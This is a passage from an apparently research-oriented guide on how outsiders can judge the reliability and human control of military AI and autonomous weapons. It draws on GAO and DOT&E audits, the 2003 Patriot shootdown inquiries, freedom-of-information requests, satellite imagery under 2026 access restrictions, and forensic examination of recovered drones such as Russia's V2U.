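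Researchers therefore need evidence that operators follow written orders in practice. A training manual can show whether instructors teach operators to open the imagery before they approve a target, and whether they teach them how to refuse one, but graduates may skip these steps under pressure. A blank checklist also shows only what operators are supposed to do. A completed checklist, with names and times for each target, is much stronger evidence that a check took place, although identical entries a few seconds apart would suggest that people were filling it in without checking.

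A reported waiver is direct evidence that a weapon skipped the senior review. The absence of a report is weaker evidence that a weapon was reviewed, because the notice to Congress may be classified and many weapons are exempt from the review. The annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, due until 2029, should show which systems officials approved and deployed. Researchers can request any unclassified version and compare its list with contracts and budget lines. They can also ask committee members to raise specific questions at public hearings, such as how many waivers the Deputy Secretary has signed. Even a full list of approvals would not show how soldiers used the weapons. To learn that, outsiders depend on people who used them and on auditors who can compare the rules with unpublished records.

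## Using official audits, test reports and accident inquiries

Some officials can check unpublished records against the rules, and some of their findings become public. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) read internal documents and question programme staff. The Pentagon's central test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves test plans and judges the results. After an accident, a board of inquiry can examine a weapon's records and interview its crew. Reports from these bodies are often the best public evidence on reliability and human control, but each covers a narrow question, and readers can easily infer too much from it.

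### How to read an official report

The objectives and methods are the sections to read first. A thorough audit of whether an office followed a policy may not cover whether its software can recognise a tank. The methods section should explain how the auditors chose their cases and whether they tested anything themselves or relied on what officials told them. It should also give the dates of the data, which may be more than a year older than the report.

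Readers should then look for what the publisher withheld. Black redaction boxes show where text was deleted, but a public summary of a classified report can omit a whole finding without any sign that it existed.

Official terms can also mislead. In a redacted evaluation of how the Pentagon's central AI office governs and buys AI, the inspector general lists one recommendation as "closed" and another as "resolved". "Closed" means the inspectors verified that officials had made the correction. A "resolved" problem may still exist, because the term means only that managers agreed to correct it or proposed a way to do so.

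GAO updates the status of its recommendations online long after a report comes out, but few readers check them. For example, it recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon replied in August 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish the work. In September 2025, GAO noted that it had heard nothing more.

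The most common mistake is to treat a completed process as proof that a system works. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a portable chemical weapons detector that went through all the tests in its approved plan. The programme then changed the hardware and detection software, partly to reduce false alarms. It had not finished retesting these changes, so DOT&E could not yet evaluate the detector accurately. DOT&E still took the detector off its oversight list in July 2025 because it considered development stable. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the detector had completed every planned test, even though no one had published an evaluation of the version that troops would carry.

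### The October 2026 review of "Responsible AI"

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) is the broadest recent audit of safeguards on US military AI. It covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for the programme, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, but that people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

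The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten parts were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four of the ten respondents said their case had none |
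| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in their guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| The 2022 plan | 29 of 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026 |
| Responsible AI posts in the central AI office | Three of ten filled in February 2026 |

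The four cases without matching requirements are the most worrying result because testers normally measure a system against its requirements. If nobody required human oversight or traceable output, testers may have had no reason to check for them. But the answers describe what was in the documents, and a team could have tested its software carefully without mentioning the tenets there. Czyz also said some of the projects were at an early stage.

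Someone may still monitor a system even if an official doesn't know of any plan to do so. But these respondents worked on the projects, so if they had not heard of a monitoring plan, there may well have been none at the time. The answers about risk are harder to interpret. Six teams had found risks, which could mean that their systems were more dangerous than those of the other four teams or that they had looked harder.

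The count of unfinished efforts has a similar weakness, because it gives every effort the same weight. One of the first efforts officials completed was appointing Responsible AI leads across the department. That is much easier than building a tool that detects when a model's accuracy is falling, so the 55% of efforts completed could represent far less than 55% of the work.

The staffing figure is more direct evidence. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while they restructured the office. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told the auditors they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council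 still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so respondents answered during the final weeks of the council's lapse and at least 14 months before publication. The auditors updated their case summaries to March 2026, but the survey cannot show how Hegseth's AI strategy changed practice, because he issued it in January 2026, after the survey had closed.

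Officials on four of the ten projects GAO surveyed said no requirements matched the tenets. GAO warned that the ten cases could not be generalised to the whole department. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Researchers would therefore be wrong to summarise the audit as showing that 40% of Pentagon AI ignores the safety rules.

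In the survey, a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the sensitive work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The buyer therefore also lacks some of the facts that outsiders cannot get.

The auditors recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both, but a GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in a January speech at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

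### Counting the Pentagon's AI

Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. In 2021 the Pentagon counted 685 AI projects, a figure GAO published in 2022. Use cases and projects may not be counted the same way, so these figures don't establish that military AI shrank by almost half in five years.

One of the two numbers is a count of projects and the other is a count of use cases, which GAO defines as specific scenarios in which people employ AI. One project can serve several use cases. For example, people could use Maven's image recognition to search for ships in one place and sort drone video in another. A research project whose result nobody uses adds to the count of projects but not of use cases. The change of unit could therefore have raised or lowered the total.

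The 2026 count was also incomplete. EconoTimes reported that officials were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher. The office that made the earlier count closed in 2022, and its successor may have asked different questions. A list of project names would resolve much of this uncertainty, because researchers could check which projects had survived, merged or ended. Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI use cases, but GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt.

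### What the test office reports

DOT&E's annual report deals more directly with whether systems work. It came out in March 2026 and covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The armed services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans, observes the tests and writes an independent evaluation for Congress.

A typical entry describes the system and its mission, then has separate sections on "test adequacy" and "performance". The test adequacy section is worth reading first, because a favourable result from an inadequate test means little. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations that year, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Shortcomings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and tests of a system that differed from the one troops received.

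DOT&E was able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective. Over the previous nine years it had found 89 of 167 effective, or 53%. The drop is weak evidence of a decline, because even at the long-run rate, four or fewer systems out of 11 would be found effective about one time in five. The systems also differ every year, and few of them are mainly AI.

The general chapters list what testers lack but give no error rate for any AI system. The office says the workforce needs expertise in software integration and data analytics to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". It wants simulated ranges where the real hardware and software of autonomous systems can run in realistic conditions. It also says that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more critical than ever as the department adopts AI, and that surveys are often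 the only way to do so. Relying on surveys limits what even an official test can establish about human control, because an operator who accepts machine recommendations too readily may not feel tired or frustrated, and so may report no problem.

The Pentagon's developmental testers, who work with engineers before operational testing, describe similar difficulties. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging, and that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively.

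The annual report's table of contents lists the Army's augmented-reality headset and the Aegis modernisation programme but not Maven, which others may have tested. The report also lists documents that researchers can request, including a report to Congress that the office completed in fiscal 2025 on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, and two completed that year on the Joint Fires Network, Maven's companion system.

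### The test office after May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He said an internal review had found functions that used resources inefficiently and slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. The idea has some merit, because the services already have testers and a second layer of review can delay equipment that troops need.

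GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit released on 30 June, examined the consequences. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The action officers who assess weapons told the auditors they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

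Those officers had an interest in defending their office. But the office had little reason to invent an admission it made in its own annual report, which otherwise supports Hegseth's reforms. In August 2025 a military test agency assessed the cyber defences of the department's version of Microsoft 365, and DOT&E could not observe because of "staffing shortages". The report doesn't attribute the shortage to the cuts, but the assessment took place less than three months after the order.

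The effect on the number of weapons under review is less clear. Breaking Defense reported that the oversight list had 173 weapons in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90. But the office's annual report gives 173 as the number on 30 September, after the order. The figure of 173 may be the total after the removals. The office also merged some entries and removed others because the programme had ended, so fewer than 90 programmes probably lost oversight. Researchers can check by comparing the lists name by name.

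Fast-track programmes deserve special attention because AI products often need to reach users quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. The auditors suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of both fast-track and classified programmes by law. They also asked whether the government should run a store for digital test data, which a contractor now manages.

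*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was ending these reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived old annual reports and oversight lists that had become much harder to find. It has also posted a redacted report on the F-35 fighter from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office. According to Defense Daily, the report found serious shortcomings a month before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The public could not read it until at least six months after the decision.

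### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Accident inquiries can provide details that annual reports would not, because investigators reconstruct a single event closely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, missiles hit a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

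The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's report on the Tornado in May 2004. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on how it was flying. The screen showed it heading straight for the crew. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, so a descending jet could meet them.

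The system also sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, possibly without warning to the crew. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the weapons Iraq had or on how to spot a false alarm. The board wrote that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their decision to fire looks like automation bias, which the training had encouraged.

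The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. The term could easily mislead a reader today, because people made the decision to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

Automation played a more direct part in the loss of the Hornet. US Central Command announced in December 2004 that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In *Army of None* (2018), former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that interference between radars probably created a false missile track. By his account, an officer told the crew to bring the launchers to readiness. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before anyone had ordered it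 to fire.

In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon and includes experts from outside government, published a short summary of its own review of Patriot. The board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq in 2003 coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units. The batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could cause deaths. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed badly, as it had in many earlier exercises.

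Outsiders learned from these publications how broad the classification criteria were, how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide, what the crew's training had left out and which equipment was missing. Without them, outsiders could have established from wreckage and official statements only that Patriots had hit the aircraft. The full Defense Science Board report stayed secret, so outsiders still cannot check much of the analysis. The British and American reviews probably relied on some of the same battery records, so they are not fully independent sources.

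The inquiries explain two failures but do not give a failure rate. They also contain little about how well Patriot intercepts missiles, which was disputed separately after the 1991 Gulf War. But they show that governments can publish a good deal about an accident involving a weapon still in service. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

### Freedom-of-information requests

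When an agency doesn't publish a record, anyone can request it under the US Freedom of Information Act. The request should go to the part of the department that holds the record and give the record's title, date range and, if possible, contract or programme number. The reports to Congress on AI survivability and the Joint Fires Network are good candidates. Requesters should ask for the releasable parts of partly secret documents, state how much they are willing to pay, and apply for a fee reduction if they are journalists or academics. The act doesn't cover GAO, because it is part of Congress, but GAO has similar rules.

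The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, or 30 in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and can then sue in federal court. A requester can also sue if the agency misses its deadline. Agencies often miss their deadlines, and more than 200,000 requests across the government were overdue at the end of fiscal 2023. A simple request for an existing unclassified document may take weeks, while one for operational records can take years.

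The national-security exemption, known as Exemption 1, covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. If an agency can reasonably separate the secret parts of a document, it must release the rest. Courts can review a refusal, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm security. An agency may decline to confirm that a record exists if the answer would itself be secret. That reply provides almost no evidence for or against the claim under investigation.

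One of the most successful requests for military records came from the New York Times reporter Azmat Khan. In March 2017 she began requesting the military's assessments of alleged civilian deaths from airstrikes, and The Times later sued the Pentagon and Central Command. The newspaper published more than 1,300 of the assessments in December 2021, almost five years after she began. Many recorded what personnel had seen on video before a strike, and the files showed that personnel had repeatedly mistaken civilians for fighters. The files contain the kind of detail that researchers need to judge human control, although they are not evidence about AI.

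In March 2019 The Intercept reported that it had requested records of Google's work on Project Maven, and that the Pentagon had found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. Officials cited a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information", which applies to unclassified material, rather than Exemption 1. A request can therefore fail even if nothing in the file is classified. Outsiders learned from the refusal that the Pentagon had a large file on the subject, but not whether the software worked.

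The wait in Britain is also normally 20 working days, but British officials who use the exemptions for defence or national security generally have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A British request may be worth trying when both countries hold a record, such as one about a shared weapon, though officials can still refuse on the ground that disclosure would damage relations with an ally.

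### Disclosure that protects secrets

Armed forces could publish much more about reliability without releasing their test files. Most simply, they could give the number of trials, the number of failures and a broad description of the conditions. If a recognition system failed in four of 200 daytime trials in open country, outsiders could use the trial-number method described earlier to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 4.5% in such conditions. They would also see that the force had reported no night trials.

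The main objection is that an enemy would notice the same gap. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing a range, such as 1% to 5%, by waiting a year, or by leaving out the conditions in which a system performs worst. Leaving out those conditions would make the system look better than it is, so officials would at least need to disclose the omission. A version date beside each figure would show whether it still applied to the software in use.

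DOT&E's annual report is a partial precedent, because its summary gives success rates for groups of systems without identifying the failures. Similar aggregate figures for AI-enabled systems would reveal little to an enemy. They could show whether the department has a general problem, but not whether a particular system such as Maven does.

The Pentagon could also publish a yearly count of waivers of the senior review for autonomous weapons. Congress already receives notice of each waiver, so this would take little extra work. Officials might object that when there are few such weapons, a single new waiver could alert an adversary to an urgent deployment. Publishing the count a year late would weaken that objection. A count of zero would reassure outsiders only if they also knew how many weapons officials had declared exempt from the review, since exempt weapons need no waiver.

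When even statistics would reveal secrets, outside reviewers with security clearances could read the full test results, including error rates by terrain and weather, and publish only a short conclusion. The Defense Science Board did much the same with Patriot. Readers would have to trust the reviewers, who may differ little from Pentagon staff if the Pentagon chooses them and edits their summary. Congress or a scientific academy could choose them instead, and the reviewers could publish their questions, their disagreements and a list of what they were not allowed to see. Some researchers would still decline, because a security clearance brings lasting limits on what they may publish, even about their other work.

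Hegseth's objection to slow committees would apply to any of these measures that delayed a weapon, but not to publishing a count after the fact. Marijan expects armed forces to accept transparency for their own operators sooner than outside evaluation, which suggests that the statistical measures are more likely to be adopted than outside review. But the Pentagon can publish statistics only if it has the figures. If suppliers keep their models as closed as the Air Force respondent described, the department will first have to write contracts that require them to hand over the test data.

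## Physical evidence: satellite images and recovered weapons

Outsiders learn from an audit or accident inquiry only what officials agree to publish. Armed forces have less control over physical evidence. Satellites pass over their bases, and a drone that crashes in enemy-held territory leaves parts that the enemy can photograph and open. Satellite images mainly help establish that a system exists, that a unit has it, or that something hit a particular building. Wreckage can also show what a weapon was technically capable of. Neither reveals much about human control, although data from a wrecked drone's memory sometimes comes close to doing so.

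### How satellite analysis works

Analysts start with resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Under the Johnson criteria, a US Army rule of thumb from the 1950s, an observer needs about two pixels across an object for an even chance of noticing it, eight to tell what kind of object it is, and 13 to identify the model. Some of the sharpest commercial satellite images have 30-centimetre pixels. In one of these, the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan, would be about eight pixels wide. An analyst could probably recognise it as a small delta-winged drone but might mistake a decoy for a real one. In a free European image with 10-metre pixels, the drone would be indistinguishable from the tarmac.

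| Type of image | Pixel width | How often | What it can show at a drone base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About every 5 days | New runways and hangars, burnt ground |
| Daily commercial optical | 3 to 4 m | About once a day | Large aircraft, groups of vehicles |
| High-resolution commercial optical | 0.3 to 0.5 m | To order | Drone types, vehicle counts, holes in roofs |
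| Free radar (Sentinel-1) | 10 m | Every 6 to 12 days | Collapsed buildings, even at night or under cloud |

Revisit time, the interval between images of the same place, matters as much as sharpness. Suppose a unit parks a launch truck in the open for two hours a day, at random times, and a satellite takes one picture a day. Each picture has a one in twelve chance of showing the truck, so over a 30-day month the chance that at least one does is 93%. If clouds spoil half the pictures, the chance falls to 73%. But many imaging satellites pass at about the same local time each day, and a unit that knows the timetable can keep its truck under a roof until the satellite has gone. In that case, a month of pictures without the truck would be very weak evidence that it wasn't there.

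Analysts date damage by finding the last image without it and the first image with it. The damage happened between the two, and a gap of three weeks allows many more explanations than a gap of one day. The images should also be similar in season, time of day and camera angle. Otherwise a longer shadow can look like a trench, and a tall building may seem to have moved.

Satellite images also help to locate videos filmed on the ground. An analyst lists fixed features in the video, such as a minaret, a bend in the road and a row of pylons, then searches satellite images for the same arrangement. Old images are often good enough for this, according to Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

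Radar satellites send out pulses and measure the echo, so they can work in darkness and through cloud. Intact walls reflect radar strongly and rubble scatters it, so the echo usually changes when a building collapses. Bellingcat used this effect in a free damage map of Iran and the Gulf, which it released on 7 April 2026 and which MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* describes. For each pixel, the software compares the average echo before and after a chosen date with the pixel's normal variation:

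t = (mean after − mean before) / √(s²after/n after + s²before/n before)

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of satellite passes. If a pixel averaged 10 units over 16 passes before the war and 8 units over four passes afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 in both periods, t is about −3.6. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop in one pixel. But a city ten kilometres square contains a million such pixels, so a false alarm rate of 1% would mark 10,000 of them as damaged even if the city had no damage. Construction and floods also change the radar echo. A radar map is therefore best for choosing where to look in sharper images, or for following destruction over a large area. Jamon Van Den Hoek, who used Sentinel-1 to follow the war in Gaza, told Supercluster that every new image showed new damage.

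### What images can establish

Satellite images have often exposed drone bases. In October 2016 the defence publisher IHS Jane's identified Chinese-made Wing Loong drones at Al Khadim, an airfield in eastern Libya, and concluded that the United Arab Emirates had deployed them there. A Wing Loong has a 14-metre wingspan, which covers 28 pixels at half-metre resolution, and its long thin wings and V-shaped tail are easy to recognise. The UN's Libya panel also linked the base to the Emirates in 2017. The images were strong evidence that somebody had fielded the drones, but analysts could identify who only by also knowing which governments had bought the type and which of them supported Khalifa Haftar, the commander in eastern Libya.

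Images can also show the effects of a drone attack before officials describe them. On 2 March 2026, CNN published a picture of a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the strike, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

Test ranges can reveal what a force is preparing to attack. In November 2021, USNI News published images of full-size outlines of American warships in China's Taklamakan desert. The images are good evidence that China was preparing to practise against such ships, but they do not show how its missiles distinguish a carrier from a tanker, or how often the missiles get it wrong.

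Satellite images cannot show software, target lists or human decisions. A drone looks the same after an update that lets it choose its own targets. Similarly, a witness cannot tell by looking at a Kargu-2 whether an operator is steering it. A control cabin and antenna beside a runway suggest that people fly the aircraft, but do not show what those people approve. A strike leaves the same crater whether an officer studied the target for an hour or accepted a recommendation in five seconds.

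### The trucks at Taji

People can misread even a clear satellite image. In the best-known case, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji, near Baghdad, on 5 February 2003. He said four of its bunkers held chemical munitions. He pointed to a truck beside one bunker as one of the signs, calling it a decontamination vehicle kept there in case something went wrong. The truck was gone in a later photograph, and Powell said Iraq had cleaned up the site before UN inspectors arrived.

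The State Department's intelligence analysts had raised doubts before the speech. They wrote in a memo, which the Senate intelligence committee later made public, that the "decontamination vehicles" were water trucks with legitimate uses, and that a fire-safety truck is commonly present when soldiers move conventional explosives. Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, told the council on 14 February that the two photographs were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

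Powell's analysts treated the truck as a signature, an object that reveals a particular activity. A signature is reliable only if it rarely appears during other activities. Suppose such trucks are present at 90% of chemical weapons movements and 60% of conventional ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing a truck would raise the probability of a chemical movement from 30% to only 39%. If the analysts had first recorded "tanker-sized truck beside bunker" and then listed the reasons for one to be there, they would have been less likely to overlook the possibility that it was a fire truck.

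Analysts can also mistake more frequent photography for more activity. A presidential commission found in 2005 that this may have happened with suspected Iraqi sites, which American satellites had begun photographing more often in 2002. If a satellite photographs a depot twice as often, analysts will see about twice as many truck visits even if the traffic hasn't changed. A researcher who counts drones at an airfield should therefore report the average number per usable image, including images that show none.

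### How access closed in 2026

At the start of the Iran war, newsrooms relied heavily on Planet Labs, a company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. On 6 March it imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Iran was exempt at first, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Within days Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and added Iran. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates the notice of the longer delay to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March.

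On 4 April Planet announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of the whole area, including those it had taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all image providers to do so. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reports that the policy was to last until the conflict ended, and that Planet would release some images case by case if they were urgent or in the public interest. Vantor, its largest American competitor, also restricted access but denied that the government had asked it to.

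The stated reason was to stop Iran from using the images to attack American and allied personnel. CJR reported in May that there was no evidence Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had its own sources of images. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he doubted an indefinite one was needed. He suspected that what the images revealed had embarrassed officials. Lair is probably right about troops and vehicles, which can move within two weeks. The government's case is stronger for fixed sites such as radar stations, because even an old picture could show Iran which of its missiles had missed.

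Planet called its compliance voluntary. Since 1992 American satellite operators have needed a government licence that lets officials order them to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. It has other ways to influence the companies. In *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, Рудич (2026) reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that American defence and intelligence customers provide as much as 59% of some operators' revenue. The same article describes gaps in the imagery of places far from Iran, including Edwards Air Force Base in California and parts of South Sudan.

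Delays in getting satellite images hurt investigators most in the first days after a strike. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, while the two sides still dispute what happened. Journalists had used early images for such checks after the strike on the school in Minab. Gonzalez told GIJN that a delay mainly affected how certain Bellingcat could be and how soon. A two-week delay therefore does limited harm to a years-long study of a drone base, but it can leave an official account of an attack unchallenged for as long as the public is paying attention.

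The Washington Post checked images that Iran, an interested party, had published of more than a hundred strikes on facilities of the United States and its partners. Reporters compared them with the latest Planet satellite images they could get and with lower-resolution European ones, and found that they matched. In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged structures that Iran's images had not covered. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. The comparison was a good test for forged damage, but it could not show how often Iranian weapons missed, because Iran had no reason to publish images of misses.

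### Alternatives, and the position in December

Researchers turned to non-American suppliers. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a high-resolution image, and resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea sell images from other companies. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* describes the growth in demand. The EU's Copernicus programme, which operates the Sentinel satellites, publishes its images for free, usually within hours.

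However, the EU also began to delay some of its images. In July, at the request of the United States, it announced a 24-hour delay for the Gulf of Oman, but declared the decision void two weeks after publishing it. In October, Bellingcat found that Copernicus images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. The European Commission admitted on 5 November that it had "restrictive measures" in place but would not confirm where, according to AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Bellingcat had identified four affected areas, including the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. A one-day delay matters little for counting ruined buildings, but Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes that it leaves people with a record of the previous day instead of a way to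 follow events as they happen.

By early December 2026, access to satellite images was better than in April but still restricted. Кенер (2026) reported in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that Planet had reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, and the BBC used them to assess damage at Iranian military and nuclear sites. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping wrote in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the no-go areas had shrunk significantly, though it was inviting orders at the time. But in November Abdel-Ghani (2026) reported in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that limits still covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, and made it harder to identify destroyed buildings and the weapons used on them.

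Planet may have reopened its archive in July while holding back newer images, or it may have tightened its rules again after the US resumed operations against Iran that month. The limits could become more formal, since NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China can easily supply images of the same places.

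Researchers should ask several suppliers for images of a site and keep a dated copy of each reply. A company's refusal to sell an image is not evidence of damage at the site, because the restrictions apply to whole regions.

### Examining a recovered weapon

Explosives specialists must make the warhead safe before researchers can study the wreckage. Investigators then photograph the wreckage where it lies, with a ruler for scale, and record its coordinates before anyone moves it. Without those photographs, nobody can link a circuit board in a laboratory to a particular attack.

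The processor, camera, radio and memory are of most interest. The processor limits what software the drone could run. A camera that points straight down is probably for navigation, while one in the nose can also find targets. A radio shows that an operator could have been in contact with the drone. The memory may hold maps, recognition software and logs, so it is the part most worth protecting from heat and damp.

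To trace the drone's parts, investigators record every part number, serial number and date code. Many chips carry four digits for the year and week of manufacture, so "2418" means the eighteenth week of 2024. The drone cannot have been assembled before its newest original part was made. Investigators then ask the manufacturer who bought the part, ask that buyer who bought it next, and continue until someone cannot or will not answer.

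If the weapon's memory has survived, technicians copy it exactly with equipment that cannot alter the original, compute a hash and work only on the copy. A list of the objects the software can recognise would show whether it looks for people or vehicles. A settings file might show whether the software was allowed to choose among them, and a log might record whether it did. Encryption or fire often makes this impossible.

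### From the V2U to the drone in Zaporizhzhia

In May 2022 Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official then at CSIS, examined reports that Russia was using AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. He concluded in *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine, but That Could Change* that the claims went beyond the evidence. Much of the case that one drone, the KUB-BLA, was AI-enabled came from its manufacturer's publicity.

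Later wreckage made the claims of technical capability much more plausible. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported that the Lancet-3, another Russian loitering munition, contained an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer that can analyse video on board a machine. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published the components of a newer drone, the V2U, whose computer also used a Jetson, from the more recent Orin series.

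HUR first noticed the V2U at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use by Russia was in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a propeller-driven drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead, a good camera and a 128-gigabyte drive. It also has a downward-facing laser rangefinder and a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. Most of the parts are Chinese. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-linked outlet, lists others from Japan, Ireland and the United States, and names one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers.

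The agency said the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* goes straight from the computer to the behaviour, and writes that this configuration enables the drone to attack "without human intervention". Several steps lie between the two:

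| Claim | V2U, as published in 2025 | Drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It carried a computer able to run image recognition | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Small Nvidia computer |
| Recognition software was installed | HUR's statement | Object-recognition code, reportedly still readable |
| The software was allowed to choose targets | HUR's statement | Ukrainian investigators' interpretation |
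| It chose the target in this attack | Inference from how the drones behaved | Ukrainian investigators' interpretation |

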